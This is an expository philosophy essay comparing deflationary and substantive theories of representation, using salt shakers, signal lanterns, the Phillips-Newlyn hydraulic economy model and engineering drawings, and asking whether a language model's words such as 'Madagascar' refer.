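# Deflationary and substantive theories of representation, and what they imply for minds and AI systems

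## What representation is, and what a cheap account of it claims

A representation is something that is about something else. A road map is about a region, an X-ray image is about a patient's bones, and the belief that Paris is in France is about Paris. Philosophers of science study representation because scientists learn about atoms, epidemics and economies largely through models of them. Philosophers of mind study it because many of them think that seeing, remembering and planning depend on inner states that represent the world. The same questions now arise about the internal states of AI systems.

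Philosophers disagree about what makes one thing represent another. Defenders of substantive theories look for a real relation between the two, such as similarity of structure, a causal link or a biological function. Defenders of deflationary theories think there is no such relation, and that a good description of how people use maps, models and talk of beliefs leaves nothing to explain about what representing is. Deflationary accounts tend to be cheap, in the sense that a thing needs very little to count as a representation. This low standard seems harmless for maps, but it is much less clear that it is adequate for thoughts.

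### The parts of a representation

Suppose Tuesday's newspaper prints a weather map with blue shading over the northern half of an island. The paper and ink are the *vehicle*, the physical thing that does the representing. The *content* is that it will rain in the north on Tuesday, and this determines the conditions under which the map is accurate. The *target* is what people use the map to stand for, here the island's actual weather that day.

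Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A radio bulletin can carry the same content in sound waves. Another newspaper can print a map with the same target but different content, showing a dry north and a wet south. Only the vehicle has ordinary physical effects, as the philosopher Frances Egan stresses in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020). For example, the ink on a printed map reflects light into a reader's eye, but the proposition that it will rain has no such effect.

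If a weather map forecasts rain in the north on Tuesday and the north stays dry, the map has misrepresented the weather, but it is still a map of the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any acceptable theory to distinguish misrepresentation from not being a representation at all. If a map were about Tuesday's weather only when it matched that weather, a wrong forecast would not count as a forecast. The same entry adds that representation has a direction (the map represents the weather, but not vice versa) and that some representations have no actual target, such as models of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off.

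Error also requires reasonably definite content, as Egan points out. If nothing settled whether blue shading meant rain or merely cloud, there would be no fact about whether the map was wrong on a cloudy, dry Tuesday. A newspaper's printed key settles what the shading means. Brains have no such key, and much of the dispute over mental content is about what, if anything, settles what their states represent.

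### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Despite the name, it has nothing special to do with intending, and beliefs and fears have it just as much as plans do. A newspaper's weather map has it too, but seemingly in a different way from a reader's belief that it will rain. The blue ink on the map is about rain because the newspaper's staff and readers treat it that way, and the same ink on wrapping paper would be about nothing. The reader's belief seems to be about rain without anyone having to interpret it.

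John Searle calls the two sides of this contrast *original* and *derived* intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without help from other minds. Derived intentionality comes from a thing's makers or users. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) shows why one might want the distinction with the example of Chinese characters displayed by Google Translate. The characters are, in a sense, about horses, so being about something isn't enough to distinguish minds from everything else.

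Searle applied the contrast to computers. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues against "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. A chess computer that we describe as wanting to take the bishop has at most "a derivative intentionality depending on that of its programmers", in the words of teaching notes on Searle from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville. The functionalists Searle is arguing against reply that a computer running a sophisticated enough program would have intentional states of its own.

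The distinction between original and derived intentionality is compelling even to someone who disagrees with Searle about computers. If all intentionality were derived, it is hard to see where any of it would have come from. So a theorist has to explain original intentionality or argue that the appearance of it is misleading.

### Substantive and deflationary accounts

The clearest definition of the two kinds of theory comes from Mauricio Suárez (2015), in *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice*, who takes it from an older debate about truth. All parties to that debate accept a simple schema:

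'P' is true if and only if P.

A correspondence theorist adds that truth consists in a relation between sentences and facts. A coherence theorist adds that it consists in fitting with one's other beliefs, and a pragmatist that it consists in being useful to believe. According to Suárez, these theories are *substantive* because each gives necessary and sufficient conditions for being true and then uses them to explain why we apply the word "true" as we do. A *deflationary* account holds either that there are no such conditions or that they explain nothing about our use of the word.

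The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) gives two examples of truths, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains the first and the physics of the solar system explains the second, and deflationists see no further explanation that covers both. Being true is in this respect like being a game. Chess and catch are both games, but no common explanation accounts for why each is a game, whereas two mammals are both mammals because of shared descent. Deflationists still think the word "true" is useful, because it lets us say that everything Smith says is true without repeating everything Smith says.

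Theories of representation disagree about whether all representations share an underlying nature, as mammals do, or are as varied as games. Substantive theorists expect to find a property or relation that maps, models and perhaps beliefs share and that makes them represent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* describes substantive accounts as treating representation as a two-place relation between the thing that represents and its target, while deflationary and pragmatic accounts add at least the agent who uses the one to think about the other. Deflationists describe only what such agents do and what the norms of their practice allow. Suárez and Solé (2006), in *On the Analogy between Cognitive Representation and Truth*, even call representation "irreducibly plural".

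A deflationary account of representation can take more than one form. One, modelled on Frank Ramsey's view of truth, holds that the concept neither has nor needs an analysis. Another, modelled on Crispin Wright's, holds that a few platitudes describe the concept in the abstract, but each field of inquiry has to supply the standards for applying it. A third follows Paul Horwich in defining the concept by its use, so the concept cannot explain that use. Suárez also warns against confusing deflationism with primitivism, the substantive view that representation is real and explanatory but impossible to analyse.

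If representation is a substantive relation, the way scientists build and use models is only evidence about which models represent, so a whole field could in principle be mistaken about it. On a deflationary account, there is no gap between a field's practice and which models represent, so the whole field could not be mistaken in this way. Individuals and even groups can still misrepresent by failing to follow some norm of the practice.

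The analogy with truth has a weak point. A deflationist about truth who relies on the schema takes for granted what 'P' means, which is why the account is so simple, but a theorist of representation cannot take for granted what a representation is about. We can write that 'Paris' stands for Paris because we already speak the language, but we can't write a similar sentence about a firing pattern in a rat's brain without first knowing what the pattern is about. The deflationist about representation can appeal to people and their practices instead, which works well for maps because people make and use them.

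### Three ways to make representation cheap

Three different claims go by the name of a cheap or deflated account, and it is easy to slide between them.

The *stipulation claim* is that, as long as there are minds, anything can represent anything, because someone only has to decide that it does. *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (Callender and Cohen, 2006) makes this claim, using the example of a salt shaker that represents Madagascar.

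The *minimal-conditions claim* is that representing a target requires little more than being directed at it and letting an informed user draw conclusions about it. Suárez holds this view of scientific models.

The *gloss claim* is that even mental states have contents only under a description that serves somebody's purposes. Egan's Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, says that mental states have meaning and accuracy conditions "only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss". A gloss, in her usage, is an informal description in terms of content, added to a theory that does not need it.

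All three conflict with the idea that a vehicle must resemble its target to represent it, but the stipulation claim and the gloss claim are otherwise in tension. To stipulate that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar, a diner must already be able to think about Madagascar. Callender and Cohen acknowledge this. They describe explaining how mental states represent as an "admittedly hefty one-time fee", after which other representations are easy to explain. Their account is simple because it leaves that first explanation to theories of mental content, which may be substantive. By Suárez's definition, their account of the salt shaker is arguably not deflationary, since it states a condition for representing (somebody stipulates it) and uses that condition to explain why the salt shaker represents Madagascar.

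A defender of the gloss claim says that the extra commitments of a substantive theory are unnecessary, because there is no special relation between mental states and the world to explain. The salt shaker example shows how easily a mind can give content to an object, but it doesn't support this view, because it leaves open how the mind's own states got their content.

Holding both claims at once seems to lead to a regress. The diner's thought about Madagascar would have its content relative to a gloss, but people seem to give glosses by thinking about things, and those thoughts would need glosses too. Egan's view offers a possible reply. She accepts that scientists start from capacities described in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is, but denies that their final explanation has to mention content. If that is true of seeing, it might also be true of interpreting, and the regress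 would end in a purely causal explanation. Whether it is true depends on whether such an explanation leaves anything out, which has to be examined in actual cases.

The minimal-conditions claim is compatible with almost any theory of how agents think. Suárez's account is about the activity of modelling, and it refers freely to agents with goals and contexts of inquiry.

### Deflating is different from denying

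Suppose a neuroscientist reports that a certain firing pattern in a forecaster's brain represents a dark cloud ahead. A realist takes the report literally. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that realists see mental representations as genuine components of the mind, comparable to maps. An eliminativist holds that there are no representations in the brain and that a mature science would drop the word. A fictionalist agrees that there are none but wants to keep the talk as a useful pretence, much as physicists may speak of subatomic particles as tiny planets. Because fictionalists also deny that the brain contains representations, Orlandi counts fictionalism as a form of eliminativism. A deflationist thinks the neuroscientist can be right, by the standards of her field, to call the pattern a representation, and denies only that some further relation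 between the pattern and the cloud makes her right.

Fictionalism is appealing, as Sprevak (2013) explains in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, because it seems to let us keep a useful way of talking without solving the hard problem of saying what representation is in natural terms. He also raises two serious objections, that the fictionalist does not escape the hard problem in the end and that fictional representations cannot play the explanatory role that representations have in cognitive science. Another worry, close to the regress above, is that pretending is itself a state of mind. Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, calls this the threat of "cognitive collapse" and tries to show that a fictionalist can avoid it.

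Egan rejects the fictionalist label, arguing that fictional objects cannot cause anything, whereas the vehicles in a well-confirmed theory of the brain are as real as genes. This answers the charge for vehicles but does less to answer it for content. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, say that on her view the gloss "does not describe anything real", and such a gloss is hard to tell apart from a helpful fiction. William Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that deflationary accounts either fail to fit scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism. Karen Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, similarly doubts that the position is stable. Egan herself grants, in a passage that Chirimuuta quotes in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, that eliminativists are right in one sense,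 because representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic explanation of our capacities.

So it helps to ask which parts of the neuroscientist's report a given theorist accepts, rather than rely on labels. A theorist could accept that there is a firing pattern with certain causes and effects without accepting that the pattern is about a cloud and would be mistaken if there were no cloud.

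### What to ask of a case

We can understand what an account of representation means in practice by asking what determines a representation's content, whether that content needs an outside interpreter, and what explains the success of anyone or anything that relies on the representation.

The printed key and the conventions of newspapers fix the weather map's content, and without interpreters it would have none. But the key does not explain why readers who trust the map get wet less often than readers who ignore it. The explanation lies in the forecasters' instruments and methods, and in how well their results track the actual weather. So even though the map's content is entirely derived, its usefulness depends on a real relation between map and world. A substantive theorist will be tempted to say that some such relation is what makes a thing a representation. Callender and Cohen would say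 that it only makes the map useful.

Eight cases test these answers. In two of them, a salt shaker on a dinner table and a hydraulic machine that models an economy, people supply the content and can tell us what it is. Three are biological: an edge detector in the visual system, a toad that snaps at worm-shaped things, and a rat's internal map of its surroundings. Nobody assigned content to these, yet the animals mostly act successfully. The other three are artificial: a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, language models that learn about capital cities and colours from text, and AI agents that people describe as believing and wanting things. These are hard to classify as having original or derived intentionality, because people built the systems and supplied their training data but did not assign meanings to the internal states that training produced.

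## A salt shaker that stands for Madagascar, and representation by stipulation

At dinner, a woman announces that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar. When her companion asks which land mass she likes best, she pushes the salt shaker towards him, and he comes to believe that Madagascar is her favourite. The salt shaker doesn't resemble the island in any way that matters here, and a fork would have worked just as well. Callender and Cohen think that scientific models represent things in the same way, because someone has decided what they stand for.

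Callender and Cohen are answering what they call the *constitution question*, which asks what makes a model a model of some part of the world. Philosophers of science found this puzzling partly because useful models contain so much that is false. For instance, a standard genetic model of a rabbit population assumes infinitely many rabbits to rule out the effects of chance. Callender and Cohen reply that nobody raises such puzzles about ordinary signs. A stop sign shares no structure with the command to stop, and philosophers of language aren't puzzled that the word "cat" can stand for cats without being furry.

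### From thoughts to lanterns

Callender and Cohen start from a view they call *General Griceanism*, after the philosopher Paul Grice. It holds that most representations get their content from a small core of more basic ones, usually mental states. Grice himself applied the idea to speech. Roughly, a speaker means that it is raining if she says something intending her hearer to believe it is raining, and to believe it because he recognises her intention.

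Callender and Cohen give two reasons for thinking that scientific models also borrow their content. First, scientists use sentences, pictures and thoughts to represent the same things their models represent, which would be surprising if these kinds of representation were unrelated. Second, models are unlikely to be the basic kind of representation, because the line between science and non-science is so unclear. Whether Freud's model of the unconscious counts as science should make no difference to how it represents the unconscious. The first reason shows only that models and thoughts are connected, but the second makes it more plausible that models depend on thoughts rather than the other way round.

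The explanation has two stages. The first explains a derived representation by somebody's mental states and a stipulation. Callender and Cohen illustrate this with the lanterns in Boston's North Church, as Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere tells the story. Revere and his friend Joseph Warren agree that one lantern in the belfry will mean that the British are coming by land, and two that they are coming by sea. Warren later learns that they are coming by sea and hangs two lanterns, intending Revere to believe this. The lanterns mean what they do because of the agreement and because Warren and Revere can think about the British, the land and the sea. Resemblance doesn't explain the code, since two lanterns are no more like the sea than one is.

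In the second stage, the theorist has to explain how Warren and Revere can think about these things. Callender and Cohen call the first stage "relatively trivial", since it only exchanges a problem about lanterns for a problem about thoughts. They call the second "a fairly deep metaphysical mystery". They mention several theories that might solve it, including ones based on the information a state carries, its role in thinking and its biological function, but don't choose between them.

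This second stage only has to be completed once, since the same theory of mental content would serve for lanterns, salt shakers, paintings and equations. Callender and Cohen add that philosophers need such a theory anyway, so relying on it creates no extra work for philosophers of science. They acknowledge that no one has yet produced a satisfactory one.

They also consider the possibility that there is no mental representation, as some philosophers have argued. They suggest that models could then get their content from some other basic kind of representation, such as language. Their account would fail only if nothing represented anything or if scientific models were themselves basic. This fallback keeps the two-stage structure, but it leaves at least as much to explain. A theorist who gives up on thoughts with content can no longer explain the meaning of words by what speakers intend, so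 she needs another explanation. She also needs to say what stipulating is, if it isn't deciding that one thing will stand for another.

### What similarity is for

People from Michigan can use an upturned right hand as a map of the state because the two have similar shapes. An upturned left hand would have its thumb on the wrong side. According to Callender and Cohen, the left hand could still represent Michigan if someone stipulated that it did, but choosing it would normally be foolish because it would be harder to interpret. Similarity helps an audience guess what a vehicle stands for and draw conclusions about the target, but it doesn't make the vehicle a representation.

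They say the same about isomorphism, and about the power to support inferences that Suárez builds into his account of scientific models. Physicists may model a gas with billiard balls because the balls collide much as gas particles do, which makes the model convenient. Other choices are merely inconvenient. Scientists don't use live jellyfish as models because they sting, and they seldom use a curve with no definite slope at any point because they usually want to calculate slopes.

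Callender and Cohen's main argument against requiring similarity is that the requirement is either too weak or too strong. Any two things are similar in some respect, and some mapping will relate the parts of one to the parts of the other. So a theorist has to specify which similarities count, and Callender and Cohen claim that every attempt has excluded models that scientists use. This is a good reason to doubt that all representation depends on one kind of similarity. It doesn't settle whether real similarities explain why reasoning with a good model succeeds, which is a large part of the dispute over models that support inference.

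The account allows for error. If the British come by sea and Warren hangs only one lantern, Revere will believe they are coming by land. The lantern misrepresents the situation, as a wrong weather map does. Callender and Cohen don't say what Warren was thinking. If he meant to hang two lanterns and forgot one, he intended Revere to believe the British were coming by sea, but the single lantern would still have meant "by land" under the code. So a signal's content can depend on a standing agreement even when the sender has something else in mind, and "stipulation" has to cover both the agreement and the sender's intention.

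### Can anyone learn from a stipulation?

*True Griceanism* (Ruyant 2021) describes Chuang Liu's 2015 objection that stipulation produces only symbols. A symbol, such as an airline's logo, calls something to mind, whereas people can learn from a map what a city is like. On Liu's view, this is part of what makes the map a representation of the city, and stipulation alone can't achieve it. The diners can't learn anything about Madagascar's coast by studying their salt shaker.

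Liu is right that there is a difference here, but we can learn from arbitrary symbols too. Revere learns from the lanterns which way the British are coming. He learns only what Warren already knew, though, and only because Warren kept to the code. Someone with a map, by contrast, can find a route between two streets that the mapmaker never thought about together.

Callender and Cohen can accept all this and reply that the salt shaker and the map both represent places, but only the map is useful for navigation. They could add that stipulation can make the salt shaker much more like a map. If the diner declares that the lid is the north of the island and that each hole is a town, the shaker's parts have their own meanings, and her companion can draw conclusions about where the towns are. Those conclusions will almost certainly be false, as are conclusions drawn from a very bad map.

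Ruyant tries to show step by step how something like a map could develop from mere symbols. He imagines a guide who shows a visitor a "turn left" sign, and then a series of signs, one at each junction. To save effort, the guide writes the series on a sheet of paper. He ends up with a stack of sheets, one for each journey visitors might want to make, and notices that many of the journeys overlap. He combines the sheets into a diagram in which points stand for junctions and angles show the turns, and puts it up in public so visitors can work out their own routes.

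The finished diagram is a map. According to Ruyant, a visitor uses it as one when she follows the rules for reading it and assumes, or at least pretends, that following them is a reliable way to get around. She may be wrong about this, so a map can misrepresent a city. Ruyant thus agrees with Liu that maps differ in kind from simple symbols, but he still explains the visitor's use of the map in terms of her mental states.

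### One scientist's decision and a community's practice

Boesch (2017), in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation*, objects that one person's decision isn't enough to make something a scientific representation. A drawing can remind a man of his nephew, and nobody else can tell him he is wrong. Scientific models aren't private in this way. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra model, a set of equations, to represent how populations of predators and prey affect each other. If one scientist announced that the model represents genetic drift (chance changes in how common gene variants are), the announcement would not make it do so.

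According to Boesch, the announcement lacks *licensing*, the activities through which scientists develop a model, respond to it and use it. Vito Volterra built his equations to reproduce the ups and downs in fishery statistics, and applied them to a puzzling rise in predatory fish in the Adriatic during the First World War. Alfred Lotka derived his from a very general equation about how matter moves between the parts of a system. Boesch asks us to suppose they had instead drawn a five-pointed star and stipulated that it represented predators and prey. Callender and Cohen would have to call the star a useless representation, but Boesch says it would not be a scientific representation at all.

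It isn't clear how much this matters. Volterra's work with the fishery statistics helps to explain why his equations were worth using, but it doesn't obviously explain why one symbol stands for the predators and another for the prey. The symbols could easily have been swapped, so that choice does look like stipulation. And the scientist who is interested in genetic drift could surely use the equations to represent it in her own notebook, even if they were no good for the purpose. Colleagues who took her to be writing about fish would misunderstand her. But she couldn't change what the equations represent in everyone else's textbooks.

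Ruyant makes a similar distinction, which he bases on Grice. Grice explained what a speaker means on a particular occasion separately from what an expression means in a language. The expression's meaning depends on how it is best or most proper for speakers to use it, whatever any one of them intends. Ruyant applies this to a tourist in New York who has picked up a map of Mexico City by mistake. She is using it to represent New York, but it is still a map of Mexico City because her community regards that as the right way to use it, and it would be one even if nobody ever used it. Warren's forgotten lantern is a similar case, since he meant one thing by it and it meant another under the code.

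The best version of the stipulation claim seems to be that people can use nearly anything to represent nearly anything on a particular occasion, but shared standards determine what maps, models and words represent in general. As Ruyant points out, such standards also exist outside science, since a dove symbolizes peace no matter what any one person decides.

The change doesn't remove the need for a theory of mental content. The people who take part in scientific practice have aims, make observations and judge whether a model is good, all of which involve thinking about things. Boesch says that even a perfect theory of mental content would leave scientific representation partly unexplained, because it would leave out the practice. If so, Callender and Cohen need a social explanation in addition to a theory of mental content.

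### A chatbot that writes "Madagascar"

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the name of the large island off the coast of Mozambique, and it writes "Madagascar". She takes the word to name the island. She doesn't have to stipulate this, because English already has a use for the word. She may well learn something from the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a chatbot's words have any literal meaning, but they accept that readers can get true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

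She understands the chatbot's answer easily, but that isn't evidence for or against the idea that some state of the chatbot is about Madagascar. She could just as easily use a salt shaker to stand for the island, and nobody thinks that a salt shaker has thoughts. But she also has to interpret what her friends say, and her friends do think about things.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the word might refer to Madagascar without any help from the reader. They describe a picnic where ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a friend, Luke, texts the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because it was Gödel who proved this. All Luke knows about Peano comes from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano,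 even though his only information about Peano is actually true of Gödel.

Mandelkern and Linzen say that Luke differs from the ants in the history of his word, since the difference can't be that he has met Peano or knows facts about him. Luke got the name from an article whose author got it from other people, and so on back to people who used it for Peano himself. Philosophers call this view *externalism* about reference, and it owes most to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. One of Putnam's examples is a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches even though she couldn't recognise one.

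A language model's training data resemble Luke's article. People who wrote about Madagascar used the name to refer to the island, and the model's use of the name descends from theirs. Some critics argue that language models can't refer to anything because they receive only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories that connect them to the world, and that the connection may hold even if the model has no access to it.

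They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. A word's history may help it refer only when its user belongs to the community that uses it, and belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They think it is an open question whether language models have such intentions. They also distinguish between a word's referring to something and the model's referring to it, and they defend only the claim about words.

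To make their view more intuitive, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text messages. He gradually learns to write sensible messages, and most people would probably say that he can refer to Peano. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reference requires seeing or touching things, but it helps less with the question of intentions. Because Izzy is human, we readily assume that he means to use words as his correspondents do, but that assumption is in doubt for a language model.

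### Does every user of a word need intentions?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history is not enough to make it refer. He points out that in Kripke's own account, someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from.

Ostertag also argues that a word's history can't settle what the word refers to. Our use of "water" goes back to encounters with H2O, but every encounter with H2O was also an encounter with oxygen, so the history alone doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Similarly, everyone who has landed on Madagascar has also landed on some particular stretch of its coast, but "Madagascar" names the island. Ostertag considers whether deferring to chemists could solve the problem, but chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on what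 they are doing, and it is hard to see how speakers could defer to just the right uses without relevant beliefs or abilities.

This argument shows that something besides causal history must have fixed the reference of "water", and the interests and intentions of speakers are the obvious candidates. It doesn't show that everyone who uses the word has to fix its reference again. Luke didn't have to work out who Peano was, and perhaps a chatbot can likewise inherit a reference that other people have fixed. Kripke's requirement is a more serious obstacle, because it applies to each new user. Ostertag accepts that if language models can have the required intentions, or if the requirement is mistaken, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring, but he doubts whether either condition holds.

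Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions are also needed because words are ambiguous. In one example, Sita sees something in a window and says that a bat is stuck there, meaning the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If it is false, her intention determined which meaning "bat" had, even though the circumstances favoured the other one.

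Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar case, in which a model writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi" and might mean either the fruit or the bird. They suggest that the surrounding text can settle this, and so can the vector, or list of numbers, that a model computes for the word, since the vectors for different senses tend to fall into different clusters. The surrounding text is evidence of what a reader should assume, but in Sita's case the reasonable assumption was wrong. The vectors are more promising because they are part of the model, but we then need to know what makes the vectors in one cluster about birds and those in another about fruit. This is very close to the question about mental states that Callender and Cohen left for others to answer.

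### Who has to pay the fee?

If the reader gives the chatbot's word its meaning, we need a theory of how her thoughts get their content. If the word inherits its reference, the theory must cover the people who named the island and those who kept using the name. If inheriting a reference takes an intention, as Kripke thought, the theory must cover the chatbot too. Anyone who claims that the chatbot believes something about Madagascar, or that one of its internal states represents the island, needs such a theory however the word gets its meaning, and stipulation can't provide one.

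Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is sympathetic to the idea that language models inherit reference from human speakers, but he objects that it doesn't explain how a model is organised to use what it inherits. The history of a word's use doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

A chatbot's internal states may still be about something, since some of the theories of mental content that Callender and Cohen mention may apply to machines.

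Luke's case also raises a difficulty for Callender and Cohen's order of explanation, which starts with thoughts and uses them to explain words and models. Luke has a belief about Peano only because he came across Peano's name, and most people who can think about Madagascar know of it only through what others have said or written. A theory of thoughts like these will have to include words and other people, so it can't be a theory of what goes on in one person's head. Still, somebody must once have seen the island and thought about it without having heard its name, and the history of the name can't explain how that thought was about the island.

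## A hydraulic model of an economy, and representation by inference

In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips, with help from his friend Walter Newlyn, built a machine that models a national economy with coloured water. The Phillips-Newlyn machine is about two metres tall and consists of transparent tanks, pipes and valves. Water in a tank stands for a stock of money, such as the cash and deposits that people hold. Water running through a pipe stands for a flow of money, such as yearly spending on imports. A pump lifts water to the top of the machine, where it counts as national income. As the water flows down, some of it drains off as taxes, savings and payments for imports, while other water joins it as government spending, investment and payments for exports.

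Suppose an economist uses the machine to work out how national income would change if a government spent an extra £10 million a year. She opens the valve for government spending until the flow through it rises by the amount that stands for £10 million. The extra water runs to the bottom, and the pump returns it to the top as extra income. Suppose the other valves let 60% of any extra income come round again as spending at home. The first round adds £10 million to income, the next adds £6 million, the next £3.6 million, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.6), or £25 million. At that point the extra leakage, 40% of £25 million, equals the extra £10 million coming in, so the flow stays steady. The economist reads the new flow off a scale and concludes that national income would settle £25 million a year higher, as long as investment and exports didn't change.

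She reached a conclusion about money by opening a valve and watching the water. Philosophers call this *surrogate reasoning*, drawing conclusions about a target by reasoning about something that stands in for it. The diners could do very little of this with their salt shaker. Suárez makes surrogate reasoning central to his account of scientific models.

### Force and inferential capacity

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), Suárez gives two necessary conditions for a vehicle to represent a target. The vehicle's *representational force* must point to the target, and the vehicle must allow competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about the target. Later writers call this second feature the vehicle's *inferential capacity*.

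Representational force is a vehicle's capacity to lead an informed user to think about a particular target, and it depends on how people intend to use the vehicle. A spiral staircase can represent a spring to one person and the structure of DNA to another. Economists could likewise set up the Phillips-Newlyn machine with figures for Britain and later with figures for another country. The salt shaker also has representational force, because the diners have agreed on what it stands for.

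Inferential capacity is supposed to distinguish models from mere labels. An inference is specific, in Suárez's sense, if a user could not have drawn it equally well from an arbitrary sign for the same target. Suárez imagines letting a sheet of paper stand for the sea and two pens stand for ships. By moving the pens, he can infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. He could also let the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, but then he could not draw these inferences.

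These conditions don't require anyone to draw the inferences, so an unused machine in a storeroom can still represent an economy. They don't require the conclusions to be true either. Suárez says that a photograph of him waving a Union Jack at a royal parade might lead a competent viewer to infer that he is British. The conclusion would be false, but the viewer would have reasoned correctly from the photograph.

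It is less clear what reasoning correctly from a model involves. In *Inference and Representation*, a review of Suárez's book of the same name, Hudson (2024) explains that Suárez's more recent work describes rules for working within the model and rules for carrying the results over to the target, both of which belong to a social practice. But the diners could adopt rules like these when they treat the salt shaker's holes as towns, and would then reason correctly to false conclusions about Madagascar. If following such rules is enough for inferential capacity, stipulation can provide it after all. Otherwise, the vehicle must suit its target in some way that the diners' rules can't guarantee. Suárez does say that models must be "inferentially suited to their targets", which sounds like a requirement of this kind.

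R. I. G. Hughes had earlier proposed a three-part account consisting of *denotation*, *demonstration* and *interpretation*. The economist at the machine denotes by letting the pipes and tanks stand for parts of the economy, demonstrates by opening the valve and finding out how the flow changes, and interprets by turning the new flow back into a claim about pounds. Suárez regards this account as the closest to his own, but he thinks it is too demanding, because it requires someone to carry out the demonstration and requires the target to exist for the model to denote it.

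### What a user relies on and what makes a representation

In *Scientific Representation*, Suárez (2010) distinguishes the *means* of a representation from its *constituents*. The constituents would be a relation that holds in every case of representation and only in those cases. The means is whatever relation a particular user relies on at a particular time to draw inferences about the target from the vehicle.

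Suárez's example is an engineer's drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge near Edinburgh. An engineer can use the angles between the lines to work out quite accurately how the steel beams meet. She can also estimate the height of the railway above the water from the drawing, but the answer will be less accurate at any particular time of day. The colour of the lines would be a very bad guide to the colour of the bridge. All these are possible means of representation, though some are much better than others. Suárez argues that none of them makes the drawing a drawing of the bridge, because we have to know what it is a drawing of before we can ask how accurate it is.

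The distinction lets him give similarity an important role in science without using it to define representation. The publisher of his recent book, *Inference and Representation*, describes the view as pluralism about means and minimalism about constituents.

Poznic (2016), in *Representation and Similarity*, finds the distinction puzzling. Suárez lists convention and truth among the possible means, and it is hard to see how either is a relation between a vehicle and a target. Poznic also worries that if the means can change with every user and every moment, philosophers will need a separate theory for each. The list looks untidy, but the examples of the economist and the engineer make Suárez's meaning clear enough. We can sensibly ask which feature of a drawing someone is using, and this is a different question from what the drawing is of.

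### Direction, error and missing targets

A substantive theorist would like to explain representation through a relation between the machine and the economy, without mentioning users. That relation might be similarity, which Suárez understands as having properties in common, or isomorphism, an exact match of structure. Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism*, argues that representation is neither.

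Some of Suárez's arguments show that similarity and isomorphism are not sufficient for representation. If the machine is similar to the economy, then the economy is similar to the machine, but the economy doesn't represent the machine. Everything is also similar to itself, but most things don't represent themselves. Isomorphism is also transitive, so if A is isomorphic to B and B is isomorphic to C, then A is isomorphic to C. Suárez points out that representation doesn't always work this way. The engineer's drawing represents the bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the drawing doesn't therefore represent Edinburgh.

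Accidental resemblance is also a problem for the view that similarity is enough for representation. As Poznic recounts, Suárez imagines a man who happens to look like Pope Innocent X in Velázquez's portrait. Anyone who took the portrait to be of this man would be mistaken, which couldn't be so if similarity were enough. Likewise, the machine wouldn't be a model of a brewery just because the brewery's pipes happened to match its own.

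These arguments succeed, but few people hold the view they refute. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, says that most people who emphasise similarity never meant it to be sufficient for representation, and assume that users' intentions give a model its direction. Andreas Bartels comes closer to the view Suárez attacks. According to Poznic, Bartels holds that a match of structure is enough for *potential* representation, but that successful representation also needs something to settle which target the vehicle refers to. Bartels suggests that this can sometimes be a causal link, like the one between a photograph and the scene in front of the camera. Chakravartty doubts this, because he thinks photographs depend on what people intend cameras to do.

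The more serious dispute is about whether similarity is necessary for representation. Suárez argues that this claim is either trivial or circular. Any two things share some property, so a theorist has to require similarity in the relevant respects. But if those are just the respects in which the vehicle represents the target, the theorist is using representation to explain representation. Poznic answers that the research question settles what is relevant before the modelling starts. An economist who wants to know how spending affects income is interested in the sizes of the flows, not the colour of the water. This seems right, and it removes the circularity, but it makes the account depend again on the people who ask the questions.

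Equations are another of Suárez's counterexamples, since chalk marks on a blackboard look nothing like the particles they describe. Chakravartty replies that we should compare the particles with the equation's content, not with the chalk. Someone who knows the mathematics can read the marks as describing a path through a space of possible states, and the particles' behaviour may well share features with that path. But the equation must have content before anyone can make this comparison, so the similarity can't be the source of that content.

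Error is the hardest problem for the view that similarity is necessary for representation. Newtonian mechanics gives slightly wrong orbits for the planets, and Suárez objects that a theory based on shared properties gives no guidance on how much error to allow. Poznic has a good answer for cases like this, which is that similarity comes in degrees. Scientists routinely attach margins of error to their predictions, so a model and a planet can share the property of having a value within a certain range.

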